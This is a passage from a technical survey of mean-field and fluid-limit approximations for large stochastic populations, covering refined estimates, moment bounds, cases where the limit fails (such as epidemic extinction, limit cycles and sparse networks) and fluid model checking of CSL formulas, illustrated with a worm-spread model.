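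The refinement did not work well at first because the original model allowed an item to disappear from the whole network. This cannot happen in the real protocol, where a node discards only items that its partner now holds. The model treated the two partners as independent, so the last copy could be lost, and in simulations of the model with 120 nodes it often was. A new model was built to correct this flaw. It has six states per node, including one reserved for a node that always has the item, and it distinguishes swapping an item from copying it. With this model, the refined estimates agreed well with simulations of the real protocol for both 100 and 2,500 nodes.

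For the larger network, the fluid limit took about half a second to compute and the refined estimate 25 seconds. A fast simulation of the model took seven minutes for 500 runs, and a detailed simulation of the protocol took almost four hours. The times for the fluid limit and the refined estimate do not depend on the number of nodes.

### Populations of unequal agents

All of these methods assume interchangeable agents, so they do not directly cover a network in which every computer has its own infection rate. Allmeier and Gast (2021), in *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems*, instead write an equation for the probability that each individual agent k is in each state s. They assume that interactions are spread thinly: any particular pair of agents interacts at a rate of order 1/n, where n is the number of agents, and similar limits apply to larger groups.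 Under this condition, for any fixed time t,

P(agent k is in state s) = x + O(1/n) = x + v + O(1/n²),

where x is the mean-field estimate and v the refinement.

To define v, Allmeier and Gast imagine a population with C identical copies of each agent. Earlier theorems covered this case as C grows, but the real population has C = 1, and nothing guaranteed that the formula would work there. They prove that it does, because many different agents average out the noise much as many copies would. The accuracy depends on the total number of agents, not on how many of them are alike.

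The constants in both error terms can depend on the time t, the number of states and the largest interaction rate. The paper does not calculate them, so these results also show only how fast the errors shrink as the population grows. The errors were small in the paper's examples, one of which is a cache, a small fast memory that keeps some of the available files. When someone requests a file that is not in the cache, that file replaces a randomly chosen one. For a cache with room for two of four files of unequal popularity, the refined estimates lay within the confidence intervals from 1,000 simulated runs. The estimates took about 150 milliseconds to compute, while the simulations took several seconds.

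The calculation is larger when agents differ from one another. The mean-field estimate needs one equation per agent and state, and the refinement needs roughly the square of that number. For 1,000 different computers with three states each, the mean-field estimate needs 3,000 equations and the refinement about nine million. In the cache model, computing the refined estimate over a long period took 14 seconds for 100 files and did not finish within 30 seconds for 300. Computing long-run values was much faster, taking 9 seconds for 1,000 files.

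As the first section explained, the probability for each agent does not determine how much the population's fractions vary. Ying (2026), in *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, therefore studies the long-run fractions and proves that their mean-square error is O(1/M) for M agents whose characteristics are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Mean-square error includes both fluctuations and bias.

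For identical agents, exponential stability is the key condition for this rate. For unequal agents, Ying also requires robustness, meaning that a change in any one agent's state must have a total effect of only order 1/M on the later path of the fractions. A further condition ensures that the equilibrium for the agents drawn is close to the equilibrium for the whole distribution. Ying checks the conditions for an epidemic in which each agent has its own susceptibility and some infections come from outside.

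*Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) strengthens the robustness condition and obtains an error of order 1/M for weighted fractions, in which some agents count more than others. The constant in this error bound may depend on the weights, so neither paper gives a verifier a numerical error bound for a particular population.

### Certified bounds without the limit

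A different approach starts from the exact equations for the averages in a finite population. These equations usually contain unknown quantities, such as the average of s·i in the worm model. Moment closure approximates the unknowns by assuming, for example, that the fluctuations are Gaussian, and the resulting error has no guaranteed bound. Moment bounds keep the unknowns and give the range of answers that their possible values allow.

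The worm model is simple enough to do this by hand. Write E[s] for the long-run average of s, and similarly for the other quantities. Averages no longer change in the long run, so for every network size

0.1·E[s] + E[s·i] = 0.08·E[i]

0.08·E[i] + 0.001·E[s] = 0.01·(1 − E[s] − E[i]).

E[s·i] is unknown, but i lies between 0 and 1, so E[s·i] lies between 0 and E[s]. The first equation then places E[s] between 0.073·E[i] and 0.8·E[i]. Combined with the second equation, this places E[i], the long-run average infected fraction, between 10.1% and 11.1% in a network of any size, including a single computer. The fluid limit of 10.6% lies within this range. The bound is certified, but it applies only to the average and doesn't limit how far a single run can deviate from it.

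More complicated questions need more moments, which are averages of products and powers such as E[s²] and E[s·i²]. Backenköhler, Bortolussi and Wolf (2019), in *Bounding Mean First Passage Times in Population Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, use moments to bound the average time until a count first reaches a threshold, and the probability that it reaches it before a deadline. They treat the unknown moments as variables in an optimisation problem. The model's exact equations link these variables, and further constraints hold for any random quantity. For instance, a variance can't be negative, so E[X²] must be at least E[X]².

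In general, such constraints require certain matrices of moments to be positive semidefinite, which is the matrix version of being non-negative. Semidefinite programming can find the smallest and largest values of the target consistent with all the constraints. The true moments satisfy the constraints, so the true value lies between these two values.

Using higher moments narrows the range. In one test, molecules appear at a constant rate and join into pairs, and the target is the average time until five pairs exist or time 1 is reached, whichever comes first. In another, a gene switches on and off and produces a protein that helps switch it off. The order in the table determines how many moments the calculation uses.

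| Order | Time to five pairs | Time to the protein threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0909 to 1.0000 | 4.0000 to 10.7179 |
| 2 | 0.2661 to 0.3068 | 6.0028 to 6.4619 |
| 3 | 0.2845 to 0.2932 | 6.2207 to 6.4079 |
| 4 | 0.2867 to 0.2886 | 6.3377 to 6.4004 |
| 5 | 0.2871 to 0.2875 | 6.3772 to 6.3835 |

The first model has infinitely many possible states, because nothing limits the number of unpaired molecules, yet the method bounds the answer to within 0.0004. The bounds are exact apart from the optimisation program's numerical error, which can be serious because high moments of large counts differ by many orders of magnitude. Backenköhler and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the moments, but numerical difficulties still limited the order of moments they could use in a model with two kinds of molecule.

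The number of moments does not depend on N, but it grows quickly with the number of agent states. At order 5, a problem like the worm, which has two independent fractions and time as variables, involves 286 moments for each distribution over all three. With ten states per agent, the number rises to 184,756. *Acceleration of Moment Bound Optimization for Stochastic Chemical Reactions* (2026) reduces the computation for long-run averages. Because each reaction involves only some of the moments, the method can replace large matrix constraints with smaller ones.

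*Bounding Transient Moments for a Class of Stochastic Reaction Networks* (2026) bounds averages at a particular time without solving the optimisation problem. It uses Kolmogorov's backward equation, which gives the expected future value of a quantity for every possible starting state. The method keeps a finite part of the state space and constructs two smaller systems of equations, one for an upper bound and one for a lower bound. These need to be solved only once, because the bounds for any starting distribution can be found by weighting the results by the probabilities of the starting states. The method needs an equation for each state it keeps, so it suits the small molecule counts inside a cell better than a network of a million computers.

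## Cases where the limit gives the wrong answer

A fluid limit can be wrong in ways that no correction of order 1/N fixes. This usually happens because the model or the question falls outside the conditions of Kurtz's theorem, for example when the question concerns an unlimited time period. Sometimes all the conditions hold but the population is still too small for the limit to be accurate.

### An epidemic that never ends on paper

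Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, study an epidemic without immunity or infection from outside. Each infected agent contacts a random member of the population at rate λ and infects it if it is susceptible. Infected agents recover at rate μ and can catch the infection again at once. The infected fraction x has the fluid limit

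dx/dt = λx(1 − x) − μx.

Suppose λ = 2 and μ = 1, so that one time unit is the average length of an infection. The right-hand side is then x(1 − 2x), and the infected fraction converges to one half from any positive starting value.

In a finite population, the epidemic is certain to die out eventually. There is always some chance that all the infected agents recover before they infect anyone else, and after that nothing can restart the epidemic.

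The expected time until it happens is easy to calculate, because the number of infected agents changes by one at a time. Let t(n) be the average time it takes to get from n infected agents to n − 1 for the first time. With n infected, new infections occur at rate 2n(1 − n/N) and recoveries at rate n, which gives

n · t(n) = 1 + 2n(1 − n/N) · t(n+1), with t(N) = 1/N.

The expected time to extinction from a half-infected population is the sum of t(1) to t(N/2), with the terms computed downward from t(N). It is 68 time units for N = 20 and 128 million for N = 100. If an infection lasts a week on average, these times are about 16 months and 2.5 million years.

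Britton and Neal (2009), in *The time to extinction for an SIS-household-epidemic model*, quote a formula by Andersson and Djehiche for large N. With μ = 1 and λ above 1, the expected time is approximately

√(2π/N) · λ/(λ − 1)² · e^(N(log λ − 1 + 1/λ)).

For λ = 2 the exponent is 0.193·N, so every three or four extra agents roughly double the time. The formula gives 53 for N = 20, about a fifth too low, and 123 million for N = 100, 4% too low. For a million agents it gives about 10^83,880.

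The time to extinction grows so fast because the drift almost always brings the infected count back up when it falls below its usual level. These falls are frequent, and each has about the same small chance of reaching zero, so the waiting time is approximately exponential. With 100 agents, the risk of extinction within 1,000 time units is therefore about 8 in a million.

Mathematicians call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable. Its quasi-stationary distribution gives the probability of each infected count, given that the epidemic has not yet died out. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) finds the same pattern when all agents update simultaneously. The epidemic fluctuates around the deterministic equilibrium before dying out, and the time to extinction is exponential in N.

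Kurtz's theorem remains correct here because it covers only a fixed time horizon. The fluid limit is still usable for periods much shorter than the extinction time, which has to be calculated separately. The extinction time depends heavily on the infection rate λ and the recovery rate μ. Brightwell and colleagues show that it is only of order log N when recovery is faster than infection, and they cite earlier work showing that it is of order √N when the two rates are equal. For a million agents, half of them infected at the start, and μ = 1, their formulas give about 25 time units for λ = 0.5 and about 2,000 for λ = 1.

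### One infected agent

If only one agent is infected at the start, with the same rates of 2 and 1, the starting fraction goes to zero as N grows, and a fluid limit that starts at zero stays there. But half of these epidemics go on to infect half the population.

While few agents are infected, almost every contact reaches a susceptible agent, so the infected agents hardly affect one another. Each of them starts its own independent line of infections, and the result is a branching process. Let q be the probability that the line started by one agent dies out. The first thing that happens to this agent is a recovery with probability 1/3 and a new infection with probability 2/3. After an infection there are two lines, and both have to die out. Therefore

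q = 1/3 + (2/3)·q².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The probability that the line has died out within a given number of events starts at zero and rises towards the smaller solution, so q is 1/2. For general rates with λ > μ, q is μ/λ. If q is 1/2 and ten agents are infected at the start, the infection dies out only if all ten lines do, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

The theorem is again correct, because a surviving outbreak takes a time of about log N to reach a sizeable fraction of the population, and for large enough N this is later than any horizon fixed in advance. *On the emergence of random initial conditions in fluid limits* (Barbour, Chigansky and Klebaner, 2015) proves an approximation that covers these later times. It uses a branching process for the early phase, whose size grows like W·e^t for a random number W, and the differential equation after that.

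In this epidemic, the infected fraction at time log N is close to W/(1 + 2W), where W is zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise has an exponential distribution with mean 2. For a million agents, log N is 13.8. At that time, the surviving outbreaks have a median infected fraction of 37%, and four fifths of them lie between 15% and 45%. From then on they all follow the same curve, with early outbreaks about three time units ahead of late ones.

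The randomness disappears if the number of initial infections grows with N, even if it grows more slowly than N. With 1,000 infected agents in a million, early extinction is practically impossible, and about a third of the population is infected at time 6.9. The worm model does not have this problem because infections from outside give it a positive drift even when no computer is infected.

### Long-run behaviour and cycles

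In the epidemic without immunity, the long-run infected fraction depends on the order of the limits. It is one half if N goes to infinity before time does, but zero if time goes to infinity first, because the infected fraction tends to zero for every finite N.

Benaïm and Le Boudec (2011), in *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime*, prove in general that as N grows, the stationary distributions of the random process can converge only to distributions that the fluid limit also preserves. A distribution is stationary if, whenever the starting state follows it, the state at every later time does too. In the epidemic, the equation preserves a population at zero, a population at one half, and any random choice between the two, so the theorem allows any of these as the limit. The finite populations all end at zero, which is an unstable point of the equation.

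Analysts often skip this question and use the fixed-point method. They look for an occupancy vector at which the drift is zero and, if there is only one, take it as the long-run state. Benaïm and Le Boudec (2008) show how this can fail, using the malware model mentioned earlier. In this model, a computer is susceptible, dormant or active. An active computer can activate a dormant one, with a probability that contains the factor D/(h + D), where D is the dormant fraction. The constant h determines how soon this factor levels off as D grows.

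With h = 0.3, every path of the equation leads to the single fixed point. With h = 0.1 and all other constants unchanged, there is still only one fixed point, at about 10% dormant, 60% active and 30% susceptible, but it is unstable. Any path that starts elsewhere approaches a closed loop, called a limit cycle, and keeps circling. Simulations with 1,000 computers did the same.

Over a fixed period, any fixed number of agents become independent as N grows, which is called decoupling. The cycle can break this independence in the long run. If one computer is active, the population is more likely to be in a part of the cycle where many computers are active, so a second computer is more likely to be active too. The two are independent only given the current occupancy vector.

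This problem has come up in the analysis of Wi-Fi. Bianchi's well-known formula relates how often devices try to send to how often their messages collide, and its derivation uses the fixed-point method. Benaïm and Le Boudec point out that the fixed point had been proved unique, but convergence to it had been proved only in special cases. In *The Stationary Behaviour of Fluid Limits of Reversible Processes*, Le Boudec (2010) reports that a wireless model has limit cycles for some settings, a result he had obtained with Cho and Jiang.

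The fixed-point method is valid if the fixed point is a global attractor, meaning that every solution of the equation converges to it. For agents with finitely many states, the stationary distribution then concentrates on this point as the number of agents N grows, and decoupling also holds in the long run. *On the Rate of Convergence of Mean-Field Models* (2015) links the stability of the fluid limit to the speed of this convergence and proves that the mean-square error is of order 1/N.

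The condition must hold for every path, without exception. In the epidemic, all paths lead to one half except the one that starts at zero, and that exception makes the long-run prediction wrong. If each susceptible agent also catches the infection from outside at a rate of one in a million, the exception disappears and the limits can be exchanged. However, this guarantees an accurate prediction only for large N. With 20 agents, an outside infection arrives every 50,000 time units on average and causes an outbreak that lasts an average of 31 time units, so the infection is present only 0.06% of the time. With 100 agents, it is present 99.98% of the time.

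Reversibility can justify the fixed-point method without a global attractor. A process is reversible if a recording of its long-run behaviour looks the same played backwards, so a population that cycles in one direction is not reversible. Le Boudec proves that the stationary distributions of reversible processes can concentrate only on fixed points of the fluid limit. If there is only one fixed point, the method is correct even without a proof that the point is stable.

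In one example, people move between the squares of a city and tend to stay where there are others to chat with. If a fraction y of the population is in a square, each person there leaves at a rate close to e^(−sy), where s measures how sociable people are. With two squares and s at most 2, the only fixed point is an even split. For larger s there are two more, each with most people in one square. The model is reversible, which rules out cycles but does not determine which fixed point the population will be near.

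### More than one stable outcome

When a model has several stable outcomes, the limit can also be wrong over short periods. The third example in the 2018 paper by Gast and colleagues is a model of group decisions in which each agent holds opinion A or B. Agents are sometimes busy with tasks. Free agents meet in random teams of three, and all three adopt the majority opinion. Once all agents agree, their opinions stop changing.

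In a large population, opinion A wins if its initial share is above a threshold. If both opinions involve tasks of the same length, the threshold is one half. If the tasks of B's supporters take four times as long, those supporters are less often free to join a team, and the threshold drops to one fifth.

Gast and colleagues used tasks of equal length and started A with 60% of the agents. With 160 agents, the fluid limit agreed well with the average of 1,000 simulated runs, and the refined mean field estimate was closer still. With 32 agents, both differed considerably from the simulations. Random fluctuations sometimes carried the population across the threshold and B won, whereas the fluid limit always leads to A.

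A simplified version, in which nobody is ever busy and one team meets at a time, shows how much population size matters. If a of the N agents support A at the start, A wins with the same probability as getting at most a − 2 heads in N − 3 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is 87% with 19 supporters out of 32 and 99.5% with 96 out of 160. The average final share of A in the 32-agent case is therefore also 87%, although every run ends at 0% or 100%.

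Even a very accurate approximation of the average doesn't give the probability of each outcome, so a verifier has to find those probabilities from the random model, by exact calculation or simulation. The limit is more reliable when the system starts further from the threshold, because crossing it then takes a larger and much less likely fluctuation.

### An equilibrium with weak attraction

The fourth example in the same paper has a single fixed point that attracts every path, but only weakly. It is the two-state model from the previous section with α = 0.75, in which the long-run bias is about −0.0975/√N instead of order 1/N. Gast and colleagues found this number by fitting a curve to exact results for different N, and left open whether there is a systematic way to obtain it.

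A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. The fluid limit is x(t+1) = 1 − 0.75·x(t)², with a fixed point at 2/3. If e is the gap between x and 2/3, then

e(t+1) = −e(t) − 0.75·e(t)².

To first order, the gap e changes sign at each step without shrinking. Applying the rule twice shows that e changes by about −1.125·e³ over two steps, which is a very weak pull toward zero when e is small. Random noise adds a variance of about 1/(3N) over the same two steps. Treating e as a diffusion with this pull and noise gives 0.26/√N for the long-run average of e². Averaging the equation above then gives a bias of −0.375 times that value, or −0.0976/√N.

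The fluctuations are a bigger problem than the bias. For a million agents, their standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for α = 0.6, where the fixed point is exponentially stable. A verifier can detect the problem in advance by checking whether the derivative of the recurrence at the fixed point is close to 1 in absolute value. A model this small also allows an exact calculation, since a population of N agents has only N + 1 states.

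### Rates that change abruptly

A drift that jumps can leave the differential equation with no solution at all. Gast and Gaujal (2012), in *Markov chains with discontinuous drifts have differential inclusion limits*, give the example of a queue to which packets arrive at rate N and where N processors can each serve two packets per time unit. After rescaling, the queue length y follows

dy/dt = −1 if y > 0, and dy/dt = +1 if y = 0.

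A queue that reaches zero has to grow at once but shrink as soon as it is positive, and no function satisfies both conditions.

Allowing a range of slopes where the drift jumps repairs the equation. At y = 0, the slope can then be anything between −1 and +1, and the equation becomes a differential inclusion. The inclusion has a solution in which the queue falls to zero and stays there. The slope of zero is the average of the two drifts, with the queue empty half the time.

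Gast and Gaujal prove that, even if the drift is discontinuous, the random path comes close to some solution of the differential inclusion over any finite period as N grows. This is as useful as Kurtz's theorem if there is only one solution, but if there are several, chance may determine which one the path follows. Suppose, for example, that agents switch at rate 1 to whichever opinion has the majority, and that the population starts exactly evenly split. Staying at one half is a solution, and so is leaving it at any moment in either direction.

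A one-sided Lipschitz condition guarantees a single solution. For a drift F in one dimension, it requires that

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ L·(x − y)²

for all x and y. The drift may jump if the jump pushes two nearby paths together, as in the queue, where L can be zero. It may not jump in a way that pushes them apart, as in the majority example. Under this condition and limits on the transition rates, Gast and Gaujal also derive an explicit error bound. For a fixed failure probability, the guaranteed distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

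### Sparse and clustered networks

In all the examples so far, any agent can meet any other. When agents interact only with a few fixed neighbours, the fluid limit can be wrong even over a short period, and a larger population does not make it more accurate.

An extreme case is an epidemic in which each agent has one permanent partner and contacts nobody else. The rates are again 2 for contacts and 1 for recovery, and everyone is infected at the start. A fluid limit that ignores the pairs puts the infected fraction at time 10 at 50%. The true expected fraction is 1.1%, because each pair loses the infection after 2.5 time units on average and can't catch it again. The expected fraction is the same for ten agents and ten million. Kurtz's theorem requires the infection rate to be a function of the occupancy vector, but here the rate also depends on which agents are infected.

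Treating each pair as a single agent with three states fixes the problem in this case: nobody infected, one infected or both infected. Britton and Neal analyse a more realistic version, in which people have contacts both within their household and in the whole population. For households of two, the differential equation tracks the fraction of households in each of these three states.

Suppose contacts within the household occur at rate 1 and contacts with random members of the population at rate 0.8, with a recovery rate of 1. The household equation then settles at 31% infected. Ignoring the households and using a total contact rate of 1.8 would give 44%, which is too high because many contacts within a household cause no new infection, as the other member is already infected.

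Households also increase the fluctuations. If infection within households is very fast, both members of a household are almost always in the same state, so N people fluctuate like N/2 independent units. Britton and Neal find that the variance is then about twice that of a well-mixed population with the same infected fraction. They also find that, in large populations, moderate or high transmission within households makes the epidemic die out sooner than it would in that well-mixed population.

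Most networks do not split into small separate groups. Pair approximation handles them by tracking the fraction of links that join two susceptible agents, two infected agents or one of each. The equations for these links involve chains of three agents. To close the equations, the method assumes that the two ends of a chain are independent given the middle agent's state. Like other forms of moment closure, this has no guaranteed error bound.

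If every agent has the same number of neighbours and divides a total contact rate of 2 equally among them, pair approximation predicts a long-run infected fraction of 33% for three neighbours, 40% for four and 47% for ten. The fluid limit gives 50% in each case, so it is a reasonable estimate when agents have many neighbours and the network has no strong clusters.

Limit theorems differ for sparse networks, where the average number of neighbours stays bounded as N grows, and dense ones, where it grows in proportion to N. In a sparse network, the population average can't replace an agent's neighbours, because each neighbour keeps a noticeable influence however large the network is. *Interacting stochastic processes on sparse random graphs* (Ramanan, 2024) surveys recent results for the sparse case, about which little was known until a few years ago. These results use the fact that the surroundings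 of a typical agent in many sparse random networks look like a random tree.

For dense networks, the single occupancy vector is replaced by a graphon, a function that gives the density of links between agents at any two positions in the network. The limit then has a separate curve for each position. *Accuracy of the Graphon Mean Field Approximation for Interacting Particle Systems* (2024) bounds the error by the sum of a term of order 1/N and a term proportional to the distance between the actual network and the graphon. Adding agents reduces the first term, but the second shrinks only if the network gets closer to the graphon. In sparse networks, the graphon approximation does not become exact as N grows.

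## Fluid model checking for a single agent

Fluid model checking calculates the probability that one agent in a large population meets a CSL requirement. Bortolussi and Hillston proposed it in 2012 for questions such as a client's risk of a time-out. An exact check has to track the agent together with the counts of all the other agents, because the agent's rates depend on those counts. Fluid model checking replaces the counts with the fluid limit, which leaves a Markov chain with as many states as the agent. For the worm model, the chain has three states whatever the size of the network.

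### The rates of one agent

The method starts by tagging one agent and calculating the rate at which each kind of event happens to it. Agents in the same state are interchangeable, so an event is equally likely to happen to any of them, and the tagged agent's rate is the total rate divided by the number of agents in its state. If an event moves two agents out of the same state at once, as when two dormant computers activate each other, the tagged agent's rate is twice this value.

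For a susceptible computer in the worm model, this gives the rate κ_inf · X_I / N for infections from inside the network. The fluid limit i(t) then takes the place of the fraction X_I/N, and the tagged computer has these rates:

| Move of the tagged computer | Rate at time t |
|---|---|
| S → I | 0.1 + i(t) |
| S → R | 0.001 |
| I → R | 0.08 |
| R → S | 0.01 |

The infection rate starts at 0.1, rises to about 0.86 at the peak of the outbreak, then falls to about 0.21. A chain like this, whose rates change with time in a known way, is called a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain.

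The same division gives each agent's share of a limited resource. In Bortolussi and Hillston's client-server model, servers send replies at total rate min(k_w · C_w, k_rp · S_rp), where C_w clients are waiting and S_rp servers are ready to reply. Dividing this rate by C_w gives each waiting client a reply rate of min(k_w, k_rp · S_rp / C_w), which is an equal share of the servers' capacity when the servers are the bottleneck. The ratio needs a separate rule when the fraction of clients waiting is zero in the limit, because one tagged client may still be waiting.

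In some models, dividing the total rate by the number of agents in a state gives an unbounded rate for each agent. Suppose a repair team patches infected computers at total rate 0.05 · N as long as any are left. If i is the fraction of computers infected, each infected computer is patched at rate 0.05/i, which grows without bound as i approaches zero. To exclude such cases, Bortolussi and Hillston require the limiting total rate to be the fraction of agents in the state multiplied by a Lipschitz function.

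### The decoupling theorem

In a finite network, the tagged computer and the population influence each other. For example, if the tagged computer catches the worm early, it infects others, which may later reinfect it. By the decoupling theorem, this feedback disappears as the network grows.

Take k tagged agents in a population of size N, and k independent copies of the small chain, all driven by the same fluid limit. Under the conditions of Kurtz's theorem and the condition on the division, one can simulate the agents and the copies together in such a way that, for any fixed k and T,

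P( the agents and their copies differ at some time up to T ) → 0 as N → ∞.

Two particular computers therefore behave almost independently in a large network, even though both are exposed to the same outbreak.

For the simple epidemic of the section on error bounds, Darling and Norris also prove how fast this probability shrinks. For large enough N, it is at most

C′ · k · √(log N / N),

where C′ depends on the infection rate λ and the horizon t. The proof builds on their certified bound on the path, which limits the probability that the population strays from the fluid limit by more than ε to 4 · exp(−Nε²/C). As long as the population stays within ε, each agent's infection rate differs from that of its copy by at most λε. Over the whole period, this difference separates one of the k pairs with probability at most kλεt. Adding the two probabilities and choosing ε = √(C · log N / N) gives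 the result.

The constants are as large as before. With λ = 2 and a horizon of one average infection, this argument needs about 170 billion agents to guarantee that a single agent matches its copy with 99% probability. The bound also grows with k. Even if C′ were 1, the bound for a million agents would exceed 1 once k passed about 270, so it gives no information about all the agents at once.

The error in the approximate probability that an agent is in a particular state is usually much smaller than this bound on whole paths. Under the conditions of Allmeier and Gast, the error is of order 1/N.

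### Next and until probabilities

A "next" formula concerns the agent's next move. Suppose the agent is in state s at time t0, and the formula requires the move to lead to a goal state and to happen between T1 and T2 time units later. To make its first move at time t, the agent has to stay in s until then. The probability of this is e^(−Λ(t0,t)), where Λ(t0,t) is the total rate of leaving s, accumulated from t0 to t. The probability of the formula is therefore

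∫ q(t) · e^(−Λ(t0,t)) dt, from t0 + T1 to t0 + T2,

where q(t) is the rate of moves from s into goal states. Bortolussi and Hillston evaluate the integral by solving two differential equations, one for the integral itself and one for Λ.

An "until" formula requires the agent to reach a goal state in time without passing through an unsafe state. As with constant rates, the method deletes all moves out of goal states and unsafe states, which makes these states absorbing. Let Q(t) be the matrix of the remaining rates, with each diagonal entry chosen so that its row adds up to zero. Let Π(t0,t) be the matrix of probabilities of getting from each state at time t0 to each state at time t. It follows Kolmogorov's forward equation,

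dΠ/dt = Π · Q(t),

and starts as the identity matrix. The answer for an agent in state s is the sum of the entries in row s that belong to goal states.

The formula from the first section, `P<0.2 [ susceptible U<1.7 infected ]`, shows how small the calculation can be. The infected state is the goal and the patched state is unsafe, so only the susceptible state has moves left. Its probability p_S and the probability p_I of the goal follow

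dp_S/dt = −(0.101 + i(t)) · p_S

dp_I/dt = (0.1 + i(t)) · p_S.

With p_S = 1 at time 0, p_I reaches the earlier value of 0.32 at time 1.7. Slightly less of the network, about 31%, is infected at that time, because some computers have already caught the worm and been patched. The until formula still counts these computers because they reached the infected state.

### Truth that changes with time

The time at which a formula is evaluated doesn't affect the result when rates are constant, but it matters a great deal in the worm network. A computer that is susceptible at time 0 has a 32% probability of catching the worm within the next 1.7 time units. The probability is about 76% for a computer that is susceptible at time 4, and it eventually settles at about 30% for later starting times.

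Suppose the requirement is

`P<0.5 [ susceptible U<1.7 infected ]`.

For a susceptible computer, this formula is true until about time 0.8, false from then until about time 18, and true again afterwards.

A program could find these times by solving the forward equation again for every possible starting time. Bortolussi and Hillston instead slide the whole time window forwards. For a window of length T, the matrix Π(t, t+T) follows

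dΠ(t, t+T)/dt = −Q(t) · Π(t, t+T) + Π(t, t+T) · Q(t+T).

The first term removes the time that drops out at the start of the window, and the second adds the time that enters at the end. The program then looks for the times at which the resulting probability crosses the threshold. Bortolussi and colleagues warn that this equation is typically very stiff, which can make a numerical solver unstable over long intervals. Because the chain is Markov, a program can avoid this by solving shorter intervals separately and multiplying the resulting matrices.

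### Nested formulas

CSL allows one probability formula inside another, and the truth of the inner formula may change over time. We can call a computer calm if it is susceptible and meets the requirement above that its risk of infection within 1.7 time units is below 50%. A verifier might want the probability that a computer infected at time 5 becomes calm within T time units.

The program evaluates the inner formula first, finding when it is true in each state over the whole period that the outer formula covers. In this example, the goal set is empty from time 5 until about time 18, after which it contains the susceptible state. The probability of becoming calm is therefore zero for a deadline before time 18. At time 18 it jumps to about 1%, because a computer infected at time 5 has about a 1% probability of being susceptible at that moment. It then rises smoothly as patched computers lose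 their immunity.

To handle such jumps, Bortolussi and Hillston give each state a copy that records that the agent has reached the goal. They split the period at every time when the goal set or the unsafe set changes, and solve the forward equation on each piece. At each split, they move the probability of any state that has just become a goal state into its copy, and discard the probability of any state that has just become unsafe. A matrix of zeros and ones performs both operations, so the result for the whole period is a product of matrices.

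In a finite population, a nested formula can have two meanings, because a tagged agent's future depends on the current state of the population and the agent is therefore not a Markov process on its own. A verifier can average over the population states that are likely at a given time, so that the truth of the inner formula depends on the time. It can also evaluate the inner formula separately for each population state, so that its truth depends on that state instead. The two methods can give different answers, but Bortolussi and Hillston prove that, for a class of formulas they call robust, both agree with the fluid calculation once N is large enough.

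### From probabilities to verdicts

By the decoupling theorem, the probability of an until formula without nesting converges to its fluid value as N grows. If the fluid value is 0.32 and the threshold is 0.2, the true probability also exceeds 0.2 in every large enough network, so the fluid verdict is correct.

This argument does not cover the case where the fluid value equals the threshold. Suppose a requirement allows a probability of at most p, the fluid value is p, and the true value is above p for every finite N but converges to p. The requirement then holds in the limit but fails in every real network.

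In nested formulas, the inner probability often equals its threshold for a moment as it crosses from one side to the other. This does no harm if it crosses at a non-zero slope, because the crossing in a large finite population then happens at almost the same time as in the fluid model, and the outer probability changes only slightly.

A curve that touches the threshold and turns back is more dangerous. Suppose the goal is to be susceptible while the infection risk is strictly above a threshold, and the threshold equals the peak of the fluid curve, about 0.76. In the fluid limit, no computer reaches this goal. If the true curve for a finite network rises slightly higher, the susceptible state becomes a goal state while the curve is above the threshold, and every computer that is susceptible during that time counts as having reached the goal, however short that time is.

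Bortolussi and Hillston call a formula robust if it avoids these cases. The definition has three parts:

- Small changes to the thresholds do not change the verdict at time 0.
- Each inner formula changes its truth value only finitely often, and its probability either crosses the threshold at a non-zero slope or jumps clear across it.
- Inner formulas that appear together, for example as the two sides of an until, never change their truth value in the same state at the same moment.

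For a robust formula, they prove that there is a size N₀ such that the fluid verdict is correct in every population of at least N₀ agents. They also show that a formula is robust for all thresholds except a set of measure zero. The exceptional thresholds depend only on the small limiting chain, so a program can detect them while checking the formula.

The theorem gives no value for N₀. If the fluid value is 0.32, a threshold of 0.319 may be safe in the limit, but the verdict is reliable only in networks large enough to keep the error below 0.001.

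Exact equality is also a problem for computation. A program that calculates two numbers to more and more digits can eventually show that they differ, but may never show that they are equal. For chains with constant rational rates, results about transcendental numbers solve this problem and make CSL model checking decidable. Bortolussi and Hillston conjecture that it is undecidable in general when rates vary with time, but prove that it is quasi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm gives the correct answer for all thresholds outside a set of measure zero. For the remaining thresholds, the algorithm may never stop.

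These results require the rates to be piecewise analytic. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point, and piecewise analytic if it consists of finitely many analytic pieces. Without this condition, even a smooth curve can meet a threshold infinitely often within a bounded period, and no program could list every time a formula's truth value changes. An analytic function that is not constant takes any given value only finitely often in a closed, bounded interval. Solutions of differential equations with analytic right-hand sides are also analytic, so analytic rates give analytic probabilities. The worm's rates are polynomials, so they meet the condition. The minimum in the client-server model has a kink, but the fluid limit passes through it only finitely often.

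The method also covers only formulas with a time limit, because the decoupling theorem holds for a fixed horizon. Extending the theorem to the long run requires the stationary distributions to converge, for example through a global attractor. Formulas without a time limit need a further condition, since even an analytic curve such as a sine wave can cross a threshold infinitely often over unlimited time.

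### The client-server test

Bortolussi and Hillston tested the method on populations of 15 and 150 agents, with two clients for every server. They calculated the probability that a client times out before its first reply and the probability that it ever times out, and compared both with estimates from 10,000 simulated runs. They describe the agreement as very good even with 15 agents, but they show it only as curves and give no table of errors.

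The fluid calculation took about 200 milliseconds for either population. It was about 100 times faster than the simulation for 15 agents and about 1,000 times faster for 150. A single solution also gives the risk for every deadline up to the horizon.

They also checked whether a client's probability of a time-out within the next 50 time units was below 0.167. Over the first 100 time units, the answer changed only once for each of the three starting states they plotted. The model's fluid limit converges to a fixed point, after which the rates hardly change, so they expect truth values to change only a few times in many practical models.

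### The worm test

Bortolussi and colleagues report errors for the worm network. They check whether a computer's first infection from inside the network comes after time 10. The probability of this over a long period is only about 24%, because most computers catch the worm from another computer during the early outbreak. The table compares the fluid calculation with 10,000 simulated runs. The corrected version in the third column replaces the fluid limit in the computer's rates with a moment-closure estimate of the average.

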